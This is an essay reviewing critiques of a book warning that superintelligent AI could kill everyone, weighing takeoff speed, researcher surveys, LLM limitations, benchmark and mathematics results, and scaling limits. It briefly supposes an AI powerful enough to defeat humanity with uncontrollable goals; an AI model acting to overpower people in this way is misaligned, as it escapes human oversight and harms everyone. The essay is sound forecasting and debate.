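Some reviewers doubted that a ban could work. Steven Levy, a journalist at Wired, thought the proposals for preventing disaster were even more improbable than the idea that software will kill everyone. His gut feeling was that the book's scenarios were too bizarre to be true, though he couldn't be sure they were wrong. Doubts about whether governments would agree to a ban don't depend on superintelligence being far off. If anything, a long timeline would make a ban more feasible, because campaigners would have more years to persuade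 governments.

### Gradual progress and the "one shot" argument

Two reviewers who take the danger of superintelligent AI seriously focused on how suddenly AI might become superhuman. One of them, Clara Collier, objects in *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk Magazine, that the book depends on fast takeoff but barely defends it. By her count, the idea gets two sentences in the introduction.

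Collier thinks fast takeoff matters because of the book's claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". If AI jumps from subhuman to superhuman, researchers will have studied only systems very different from the one they have to control. If it improves gradually, each system will be fairly similar to the one before, and researchers can learn from their mistakes. Most people in AI safety, she says, expect enough continuity for current research to be useful. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario she calls relatively extreme, predicts that several competing AIs will become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which would give people chances to catch them.

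Collier's evidence for gradual progress is that AI has so far followed fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a "village idiot" and that of Einstein. Collier replies that AI has now spent plenty of time there.

Yudkowsky answered an earlier version of Collier's review by saying he doesn't believe his arguments depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagrees. She argues that without a radical discontinuity, it is very hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

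Both have a point. Even if AI improves smoothly, there will be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody will have tested alignment methods on a system in that position. The book's supplement makes this argument, saying that an AI that people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus reports that the supplement compares this to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and then sending it to Mars.

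But the speed and smoothness of progress affect how bad the problem is. A spacecraft designer who had already landed on the Moon and several asteroids would have a better chance at Mars than one who had never left the ground. Kraus similarly criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares for not explaining why they expect such a clean break between AI that is safe to study and AI that is too powerful to stop. Without fast takeoff, the "one shot" argument still supports a serious risk of failure, but it gives much weaker support to the near-certainty in the book's title.

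Progress can be both gradual and fast. Collier says AI safety researchers broadly agree that, at the current rate, AI will soon match or exceed human intelligence. Her review is therefore evidence about how AI might reach superintelligence, and it doesn't support the view that superintelligence is far off.

Kelsey Piper comes closer to that view in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. She expects the leading companies' current projects to produce AI that is "superintelligent in some respects but far from a general superintelligence", more like a much better ChatGPT than a machine with long-term goals of its own. She accepts that everyone would die if somebody built such a machine, but bets that nobody will succeed. She admits that this is only a guess, and she tells sceptics who think the disaster is impossible that the evidence is against them, because AI models "keep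 rapidly improving in every way that we know how to measure".

Piper also thinks the book assumes, without saying so, that there is no sense in waiting for more warning signs before a ban. That assumption is correct if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, since the proof would come too late. But she found the idea of an overnight jump the weakest part of the book's argument. If she is right and progress is gradual, governments may get better evidence than they have now while there is still time to use it.

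According to Piper, Yudkowsky answers that if a plane has a 50% chance of crashing, you ground it first and run the tests afterwards. The analogy works well if the plane is about to take off. If take-off is ten years away, engineers can run many tests in the meantime, and grounding the plane today would achieve little. Gradual progress doesn't remove the need to stop at some point, but it makes waiting for better evidence before stopping less reckless than the analogy suggests.

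Kraus thinks the years before superintelligence could bring visible disruption, such as job losses, deepfake scams or bioterrorism, and that public alarm could lead governments to act. The supplement's reply is that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says assessing this claim properly would take a book of its own. If shocks don't prompt governments to act, waiting for a shock is dangerous, but it is also less clear what would persuade governments to sign MIRI's treaty.

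### Whether the reviewers speak for the field

Most of the people quoted so far are journalists or critics. They can find gaps in an argument as well as anybody, but their opinions are poor evidence of what AI researchers believe, and Marcus is only one researcher.

In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay from autumn 2026, Soares says that a weaker version of his view "has gone mainstream among AI researchers". The weaker view is that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction. He points to employees of AI companies who had just resigned or otherwise sounded the alarm.

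Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes the same events with much less sympathy. A 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic and written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI in the next ten years above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable". The essay complains that journalists assume the people who make AI know best, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender on how news coverage shapes who is seen as an expert. It says critics end up ignored or in a "sceptics box".

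The views of a few alarmed insiders or a few unconvinced reviewers can't establish what most researchers think. The 10% figure is also mainly about danger. Hubinger's version has a deadline, so he must think there is at least a 10% chance that AI powerful enough to kill everyone will exist within ten years. But he could still think such AI is probably further away.

Surveys are a better guide, though they also have problems. Sceptics most often cite one from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. In March 2025, its presidential panel on the future of AI research published a report based partly on a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. In the survey, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI.

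The question was about a method and had no date in it, so the result doesn't show that 76% of researchers think AGI is far away, though people sometimes quote it that way. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea as important as the transformer, and expects somebody to have it by 2030, would answer "unlikely" and still have a short timeline. Yudkowsky might answer the same way, since he guesses that between zero and two such ideas are missing. The result is good evidence that many researchers doubt the current method. It would be evidence of a long wait only if they also thought that new ideas would be slow to arrive, or that companies would be slow to adopt them.

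In the same survey, about 70% of respondents opposed halting research aimed at AGI until there are mechanisms for fully controlling it. This gives some support to Shariatmadari's remark about consensus, at least on policy, though respondents may have had reasons other than doubting that AGI is close.

AI Impacts, a research group, carried out its fourth survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2042.

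In AI Impacts' previous survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 50% date was 2047 when respondents were asked in 2023 about tasks and 2116 when they were asked about occupations, so a single year from a survey like this shouldn't be taken too literally. Still, 2042 is five years earlier than 2047 and falls within the twenty years in which MIRI expects superintelligence, although human-level AI is a lower bar. The answers behind the 2042 date were already 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and the respondents might answer differently now.

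The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and reported the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, and the median for a separate group of superforecasters was 2047.

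The 2050 figure alone appears to understate the experts' scepticism, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Half of the remaining 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60% chance that it comes later or not at all. This is approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.

The institute also set a demanding standard. An AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system could be better than most lawyers and programmers and still fail because it fell short in one other occupation. Most of the panel would then have to agree that it had passed. If Yudkowsky is right that experts will keep arguing about AGI until very late, their disagreement could account for some of the delay in this forecast.

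These results are compatible. A single researcher could believe that scaling today's methods won't produce AGI, that new methods will bring AI to human level at most tasks in about 2042, and that the last few occupations won't be automated until 2050. She would be in the majority at AAAI and typical of both AI Impacts' respondents and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. A journalist could accurately describe her as a sceptic or as somebody who expects human-level AI within her working life.

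All the dated forecasts are for human-level AI or AGI. Superintelligence would come later, after however long it takes to advance from that level.

The field is more cautious than MIRI about how soon superintelligence will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give AGI, by their definition, a 40% chance of existing by 2050, whereas MIRI would be surprised if superintelligence took that long. But the experts' answers contradict reviewers like Aron who treat the whole subject as science fiction. A 40% chance is large enough for governments to plan around, even if it doesn't settle what they should do this year.

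The experts may also be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. AI can do well on benchmarks, which are standard tests, long before it can replace a professional, so underestimating test scores doesn't prove that 2050 is too late a date for AGI. But it is a reason to give somewhat more weight to earlier dates than the experts do.

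## The argument that language models are the wrong kind of system

Researchers who doubt that scaling will produce AGI often think that LLMs lack something intelligence requires, and that more data and computing power won't supply it. The strongest version of their argument is about how LLMs learn. LLMs train mostly on what people have already written, so they can become extremely good at things people have written a lot about. Developers can train them further on tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as programming and much of mathematics. But anyone trying to run a company, win a war or take over the world will keep meeting situations that nobody has written about, with nobody to check their answers, and will have to learn from whatever happens. If LLMs can't learn this way, their rising test scores are poor evidence that superintelligence is near, because the tests mostly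 cover what LLMs were always likely to be good at.

Most of this argument comes from five researchers, few of whom were responding to MIRI. Marcus reviewed the book. LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in 2023, two years before MIRI's call for a ban. François Chollet, who designs tests for AI, wrote an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2017, and Yudkowsky replied through MIRI, but Chollet's objections to LLMs are a separate matter. Richard Sutton and Andrej Karpathy gave their views in autumn 2025, in interviews with Dwarkesh Patel about how AI learns. Neither man was discussing a ban, so people who cite the interviews against MIRI are applying them to a different question.

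### Four things LLMs may lack

LeCun's main complaint is that LLMs have no proper model of the physical world. He thinks intelligence depends on predicting the results of actions, as a person does when pushing a glass towards the edge of a table. Babies learn a lot about the physical world by watching, before they can talk. Writers leave most of this knowledge out because their readers already have it. LeCun now works at AMI Labs on systems that he hopes will learn more like children do.

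LeCun's best evidence is that robots and cars lag far behind chatbots. In November 2026, after Elon Musk claimed that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that nobody yet had "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while car companies have billions of hours of training data. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes people who disagreed with him, one of whom pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying customers.

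An AI that couldn't cope with the physical world would fall short of superintelligence on most definitions, including the one in *The Problem*, which covers economic and military ability. It might still be able to do AI research, since nearly all of that happens on computers. MIRI wants a halt before anyone automates AI research, so a weakness in robotics is only limited evidence that there is plenty of time.

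Marcus and Chollet are more concerned with reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Marcus thinks neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. He wants developers to combine them with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to explicit facts, as a calculator or a chess program does. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. LeCun made a similar point in May 2026 when, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

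Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error, thinks LLMs are the wrong starting point because they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. Developers usually don't change a model's parameters after training. The model can use what a user tells it within a conversation, but the conversation doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't learn on the job as an employee would. This limits its usefulness, however clever it is.

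Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, made the same complaint about memory and guessed that AGI was about a decade away. But he called the remaining problems tractable, so he was describing engineering problems, whereas Sutton expects a different kind of system to replace LLMs. People who quote the two men together tend to miss this difference.

Some people who build LLMs agree that this gap exists. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in May 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he thought they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

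Developers can partly make up for the missing memory by letting a model save notes and training new versions on what earlier ones did. A company could in principle train the next version on the experience of millions of copies of a model, which is more than any human employee could learn from. Nobody has shown that this works as well as a person learning a job over several years, particularly where it is hard to tell whether the work went well.

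The last gap is that LLMs need far more data than people do. The usual example is LeCun's teenager, who learns to drive quickly, but as one person replied to LeCun, the 17-year-old "had 17 years of training". He has himself estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs of early 2024 had from text. If so, the teenager learns quickly because of an enormous amount of earlier experience, and the fair comparison is with how quickly a trained AI can learn something new.

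For superintelligence, the answer matters most where data are hard to get. An AI that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person does can still overtake people at tasks that a computer can simulate quickly. It would have much more trouble in biology, where each experiment may take weeks.

### LeCun's error argument

LeCun also has a mathematical argument, which he used in talks in 2023. An LLM writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose that each step has a probability *e* of taking the answer somewhere from which it can no longer be correct. The probability that an answer of *n* steps is correct is then

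(1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 500 steps without an error is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% raises that chance to 61%, but it falls to 0.7% again at 5,000 steps, so greater accuracy only delays the decline. LeCun concluded that LLMs that work this way can't be made reliable without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Real mistakes bunch together, because a model that has misunderstood a question will get many steps wrong. For the same average error rate, more answers will therefore be free of mistakes than the formula predicts.

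The assumption about correction matters more. LLMs trained to reason write out long working before they answer, and they often notice a mistake and go back. They can also use tools, such as running a program to see whether it works. If checking catches and repairs 90% of errors, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of getting 500 steps right rises from 0.7% to 61%. If it repairs 99%, the chance is 95%.

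Repeated attempts help even more when a computer can check whether an answer is correct. If each attempt has only LeCun's 0.7% chance of being correct, and the attempts are independent, there is about a 96% chance that at least one of 500 attempts is correct. The computer can discard the others.

This helps LLMs only on tasks where somebody or something can spot the mistakes. A model can run a computer program immediately to see whether it works, but it can't quickly find out whether a ten-year business plan is good. If it uses its own judgement to check the plan, it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. LeCun's formula is therefore a poor reason to think LLMs can't do long tasks, though it is a better reason to expect them to improve more slowly where checking is difficult.

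### Puzzles designed to be unfamiliar

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests that people find manageable but AI can't pass by remembering training data. In ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, the person or program sees a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle was solved by at least two people within two attempts, and the average person who took the test scored about 60%. The foundation reported that the top score among the 1,455 teams in its 2025 contest was 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. By February 2026 it had verified a score of 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which cost far more to run.

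*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test, which was meant to be harder. It consists of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in spring 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models. These results were strong evidence for the view that LLMs can't handle new problems.

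On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

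| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Astra's score depended heavily on how much reasoning it did when it used the Standard harness, but hardly at all when it used the other one. This suggests that much of what Astra lacked in the Standard runs was memory. OpenAI had found something similar with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could retain its reasoning, although no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

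Critics thought the higher number was misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the objection in its title, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* noted that rival developers couldn't use the adapter. That is a good reason to use 62.7% when comparing Astra with other companies' models, but a weaker one when comparing it with people, who also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A person who could remember the previous move only from written notes would probably do worse too.

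Even the lower score, which rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about half a year, is evidence against the claim that LLMs can't deal with unfamiliar problems. Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is relevant to Chollet's definition because it concerns how efficiently a system learns. Within a game, at least, a trained model can now learn from less experience than most people need, although it has had a vast amount of training beforehand.

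The games are still much simpler than real life. They have fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and they don't last for months. ARC Prize said that a near-perfect score doesn't prove AGI. It designs each generation of tests to measure what people can do that AI still can't, and so far AI has caught up with each one faster than the last. This doesn't show that the gap has closed, but predictions based on the latest test have tended to turn out wrong.

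ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. He may well have been right that AI needed such models. But if a company that builds LLMs has now produced a system that makes its own, the lack of them is no longer a reason to think LLMs are stuck. Marcus said the key question is how robust the ability is, and complained that OpenAI had told outsiders little about how the system works. Nobody outside OpenAI can say with much confidence how far Astra is still an ordinary LLM.

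### Open problems in mathematics

In one respect, an open problem in mathematics is a better test than a puzzle whose designer knows the answer, because an AI can't have already seen the solution. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an LLM had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls the first somewhat famous problem resolved by an LLM. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. As of 20 November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it.

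On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. Counts of the results in them differ. Understanding AI counts 706, while The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) counts more than 350. Some of the manuscripts later needed correction or withdrawal. The most celebrated result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

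Companies announce their successes, so these results don't show how often AI fails. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more controlled test on 68 unsolved problems from the collection that the mathematician Paul Erdős left. AI solved two of them, about 3%, within a fixed budget. A human mathematician given the same list might not have solved any, but the result counters the impression that AI can now solve whatever people give it.

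The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that every point where the Riemann zeta function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Mathematicians use the function to study how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with an internal version of the company's model, Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

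A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than a similar one. They then ran several proof checkers, two of which have been mathematically proven never to accept an invalid proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes further checks at the University of Waterloo, which also found no errors.

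Understanding the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein's 265-page guide, a working draft, still depends on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize, and its rules require publication, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Those are conditions for recognition, and it would be very surprising if the proof turned out to be wrong.

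The proof is also a counterexample to LeCun's formula. Alpöge's version ran to 17 million lines in 175,187 files. If each file had an independent 1% chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance that all of them were correct would be practically zero. Errors could be corrected because Lean rejects faulty steps, and the model can then try again.

### How far the mathematics generalises

Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people had misinterpreted it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he argued that Claude couldn't have produced the proof without an exceptionally talented mathematician guiding it. He also pointed out that fields such as medicine and business have no equivalent of Lean and its library, Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people had already formalized. He compared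 the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and didn't lead to much else.

Alpöge's own account partly supports him. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and someone with less mathematical taste might have sent Claude in the wrong direction. But he says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and he hadn't mastered all the mathematics in the proof when he announced it. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the problem, told AFP that he didn't think any human was about to find it. Claude's need for guidance is good evidence that it isn't a superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that LLMs can't contribute new ideas.

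The comparison with Deep Blue is also somewhat weaker now. Marcus mentioned that the proof was 250,000 pages long, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge has since said this figure was a joke. Alpöge admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage", and on 25 November a group at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The proof was long mainly because nobody had tidied it. It is still unclear how much trial and error Claude needed to find it.

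His point about checking is harder to rebut. He predicted in 2024 that AI would improve most in fields where a computer can verify the answers, and so far that has been a good prediction. Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI allows that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky draws a different conclusion from the same observation. As quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and thinks that includes improving AI. If he is right, governments might not gain much time even if Marcus is correct about weddings and contracts.

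AI research is partly testable. A developer can measure whether a new training method reaches the same performance with less computing power, and an AI could try many such methods. Testing whether one model has better judgement than another is harder, and large experiments are expensive, so an AI can't make 500 attempts as it might at a proof. The proof therefore makes it more likely that AI will soon take over parts of AI research, but it doesn't establish that a research programme could run without people who know what is worth trying. That knowledge is roughly what Alpöge contributed.

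The result also contradicted a sceptical prediction by Terence Tao, who is among the best mathematicians alive and has worked a lot with AI. Mowshowitz notes that 35 days before the announcement, Tao said the Riemann hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050. His mistake resembles Wilbur Wright's guess that human flight was fifty years away, though it doesn't mean LeCun and Sutton are wrong.

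### The sceptics' position in late 2026

None of this has changed the main sceptics' conclusion. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that LeCun still considers LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. His November remarks about driving and robots came two days after the Riemann announcement. They are consistent with what he has always said about the physical world, where the evidence in his favour is strongest. But they don't explain how a system that only stores knowledge could have produced a new proof.

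In July, Marcus published *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, a response to claims that the "singularity" had arrived. He listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans ought to be able to do, taken from a bet he had made 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, AI could do no more than two. He thinks superintelligence will probably not arrive this decade, but warned that it could be "out of our control" if people don't become much better at AI safety.

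Marcus is a party to the bet, so his count isn't independent. A forecast of "most likely not this decade" covers only the next few years, so a superintelligence in 2035 would be consistent with both that forecast and MIRI's own guess.

### MIRI's reply and the missing idea

Yudkowsky and Soares address this argument in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, a page in the book's online supplement, without naming any critic. They leave the question open, as MIRI's essay on timing does, and expect researchers to find another approach if LLMs fall short. They point out that LLMs now write long chains of reasoning and then review them, although people used to object that LLMs could think only in a single pass. They discuss LLMs because that is the approach that currently works, but they wrote the book "to warn people about superintelligence".

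This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a flaw in LLMs refutes the book. The book's thesis isn't limited to LLMs, and a successor would probably still be a large network whose goals nobody could reliably choose. LeCun is trying to build a successor himself, so he is unlikely to object that none is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares's reply is less complete when the claim is only that superintelligence is far off. They say that other approaches may get there "soon", and their main evidence is that the field has a habit of overcoming obstacles. It does, but the obstacles people remember are mostly the ones researchers have already overcome. LeCun and Sutton may have identified one that will take thirty years to overcome.

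A missing idea delays superintelligence by an unknown amount of time, so a sceptic who expects a long delay needs further evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that sufficiently important ideas turn up at random, once a decade on average. If superintelligence needs one more of them, the chance that it turns up is 39% within five years and 86% within twenty. If each of the four gaps needs a separate idea of that importance, the chance that all four turn up within twenty years is only about 14%.

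The rate in that example is invented, and a field with far more money and people than it had ten years ago may produce ideas faster. The argument depends on how many ideas are needed. Sceptics have a strong case for a long wait if the gaps are deep and unrelated, but a weak one if a single advance, such as a good way for models to keep learning after training, would close most of them. The results of 2026 slightly favour the second possibility. Better memory raised Astra's score on unfamiliar games by more than a third of the scale, without any new theory of reasoning. Robotics has had no comparable improvement, so acting in the physical world may well be a separate problem.

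If researchers found a missing idea, its effects might appear soon afterwards, because the companies looking for it already own enormous data centres and could try a promising method on a large scale almost at once. If the new method also learned from as little data as a child does, it might need fewer chips than an LLM. A treaty that relied mainly on finding large clusters of chips would then be less effective, and MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would matter more.

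## The argument that progress from scaling will level off

Someone can think LLMs are the right kind of system and still expect their progress to slow. Each further gain from scaling takes more text, electricity and money than the last. If any of these runs short before anyone builds a superintelligence, progress could level off for years even if the basic method is sound.

### What a scaling law predicts

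The scaling laws that Collier cited are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. One of the best-known versions comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers estimate the values of the other symbols from experiments. *A* and *B* set the size of the errors from too small a model or too little data, and α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as *N* and *D* grow. *E* is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next.

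Hoffmann and colleagues put α at 0.34, so multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the term A/N^α to 10^−0.34, or about 46%, of its original value. A second tenfold increase cuts it to 21%, and a third to just under 10%. The three increases remove 54%, 25% and 11% of the term's original value, although each one needs ten times as many parameters as the one before.

The effect on the total loss is smaller still. By the same estimates, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text has a loss of about 1.94, of which *E* accounts for 1.69. Increasing the parameters tenfold would lower the loss to about 1.89.

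An LLM can become much more useful even when its average error seems to be levelling off. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are easy to guess, but the proof's correctness depends on a few that are hard. A model that learned to get those few right would barely lower its average error, yet its proofs would go from worthless to correct. Another model could lower its average error by the same amount by memorising the careers of minor footballers, which wouldn't improve its proofs.

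MIRI itself says that the measures in scaling laws reveal little of practical importance about what a system can do, and that attempts to match some quantity of computing power to human-level intelligence are almost purely speculative. This is as much a problem for sceptics who conclude from a flattening loss that ability will flatten too as it is for anyone who predicts a date by extending a trend to a supposedly human level of computing power. It also weakens Collier's use of scaling laws as evidence for gradual progress, since the average error can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly.

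*E* is also not a ceiling on intelligence. A system that reached it would predict the next line of a mathematician's proof as well as anything could, which would take a great deal of mathematical ability.

### Where the limits might be

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI scaling myths* (2024) that people had misunderstood the research on scaling and so saw progress as more predictable than it was. They also saw signs that developers were already at the limit of high-quality training data and were under market pressure to build smaller models. They concluded that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI".

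Data is the limit that follows most directly from the formula. If *D* stops growing, the term B/D^β stays the same, however large the model becomes. In the example above, that term makes up about two-thirds of the error other than *E*, so even an infinitely large model could remove only the other third. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had published the equivalent of roughly 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use all of it some time between 2026 and 2032. Developers can also train models on text written by other models, but The Information reported in 2024 that this was making OpenAI's next model resemble its old ones too closely.

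Companies can get more chips and electricity, but only slowly, because new chip factories and power stations take years to build. They can increase spending faster, but they can't keep multiplying it indefinitely. A company that spent $1 billion on training a model and tripled its spending every year would be spending $243 billion after five years and more than $2 trillion after seven. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, asked in 2024 whether anyone was really going to train models that cost hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

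Brown helped develop one way around the problem, letting a model reason for longer before it answers, but this also becomes expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, found that a model typically needs about 100 times as much computation to raise its score on a hard mathematics test from 20% to 80%. Companies could afford that at first because their models had been doing very little reasoning. Another factor of 100 would be much harder to pay for. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

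*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts a slowdown for a related reason. Much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL was at first a tiny part of the cost of building a model, so companies could increase it very quickly. Once it makes up a large part of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. The post expects this to happen in 2026 or 2027, but it also treats the pace of progress at the time as a sign that AGI might be about three years away.

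People also use "plateau" for situations with very different consequences. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, could stop producing gains while developers improved models in other ways. Test scores could keep rising while people who use AI at work noticed little difference. Or every known method could stop producing gains at once. Only this last situation would be likely to delay superintelligence by many years.

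Some sceptics don't predict a plateau in any of these senses. *A Bear Case*, a forecast from early 2025, predicts that pre-training will keep producing better models but that no known method will lead to AGI. A June 2026 note on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* calls "plateau" a poor choice of word. It compares LLMs to chess programs, where each new version of Stockfish easily beats the one before and none will ever take over the world. This is the previous section's argument that LLMs lack something important, and rising scores on what they are already good at can't refute it.

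### MIRI's reply on data, power and money

In *But won’t we run out of data*, a page in their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI will probably get past limits on resources. People learn from far less data than LLMs do, so a mind can be much more efficient than today's AI. A shortage of text would therefore hold developers back only until they found better methods. Similarly, a human being runs on about 100 watts, so general intelligence doesn't inherently require a power station.

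Their other evidence about power is more useful for judging how long a shortage might last. They say leading AI hardware has become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They also cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If both trends continued, the electricity needed for a given result would fall by about three-quarters every year. A developer with a fixed supply of power could then get the effect of ten times as much computation roughly every 20 months. Effective computation would still grow, though more slowly than it has while companies have also been building more data centres.

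The comparison with people shows that learning from less data is possible, but not when AI will be able to do it. The Sun likewise proves that fusion works, yet fusion power has taken longer to develop than predicted. Researchers may find a way in 2028 for AI to learn from as little data as a child does, or they may still be looking in 2060.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that funding dried up in the "AI winters" of the 1970s to 1990s because the money came from governments and the AI of the time didn't work. ChatGPT, by contrast, brought in $3.7 billion in 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

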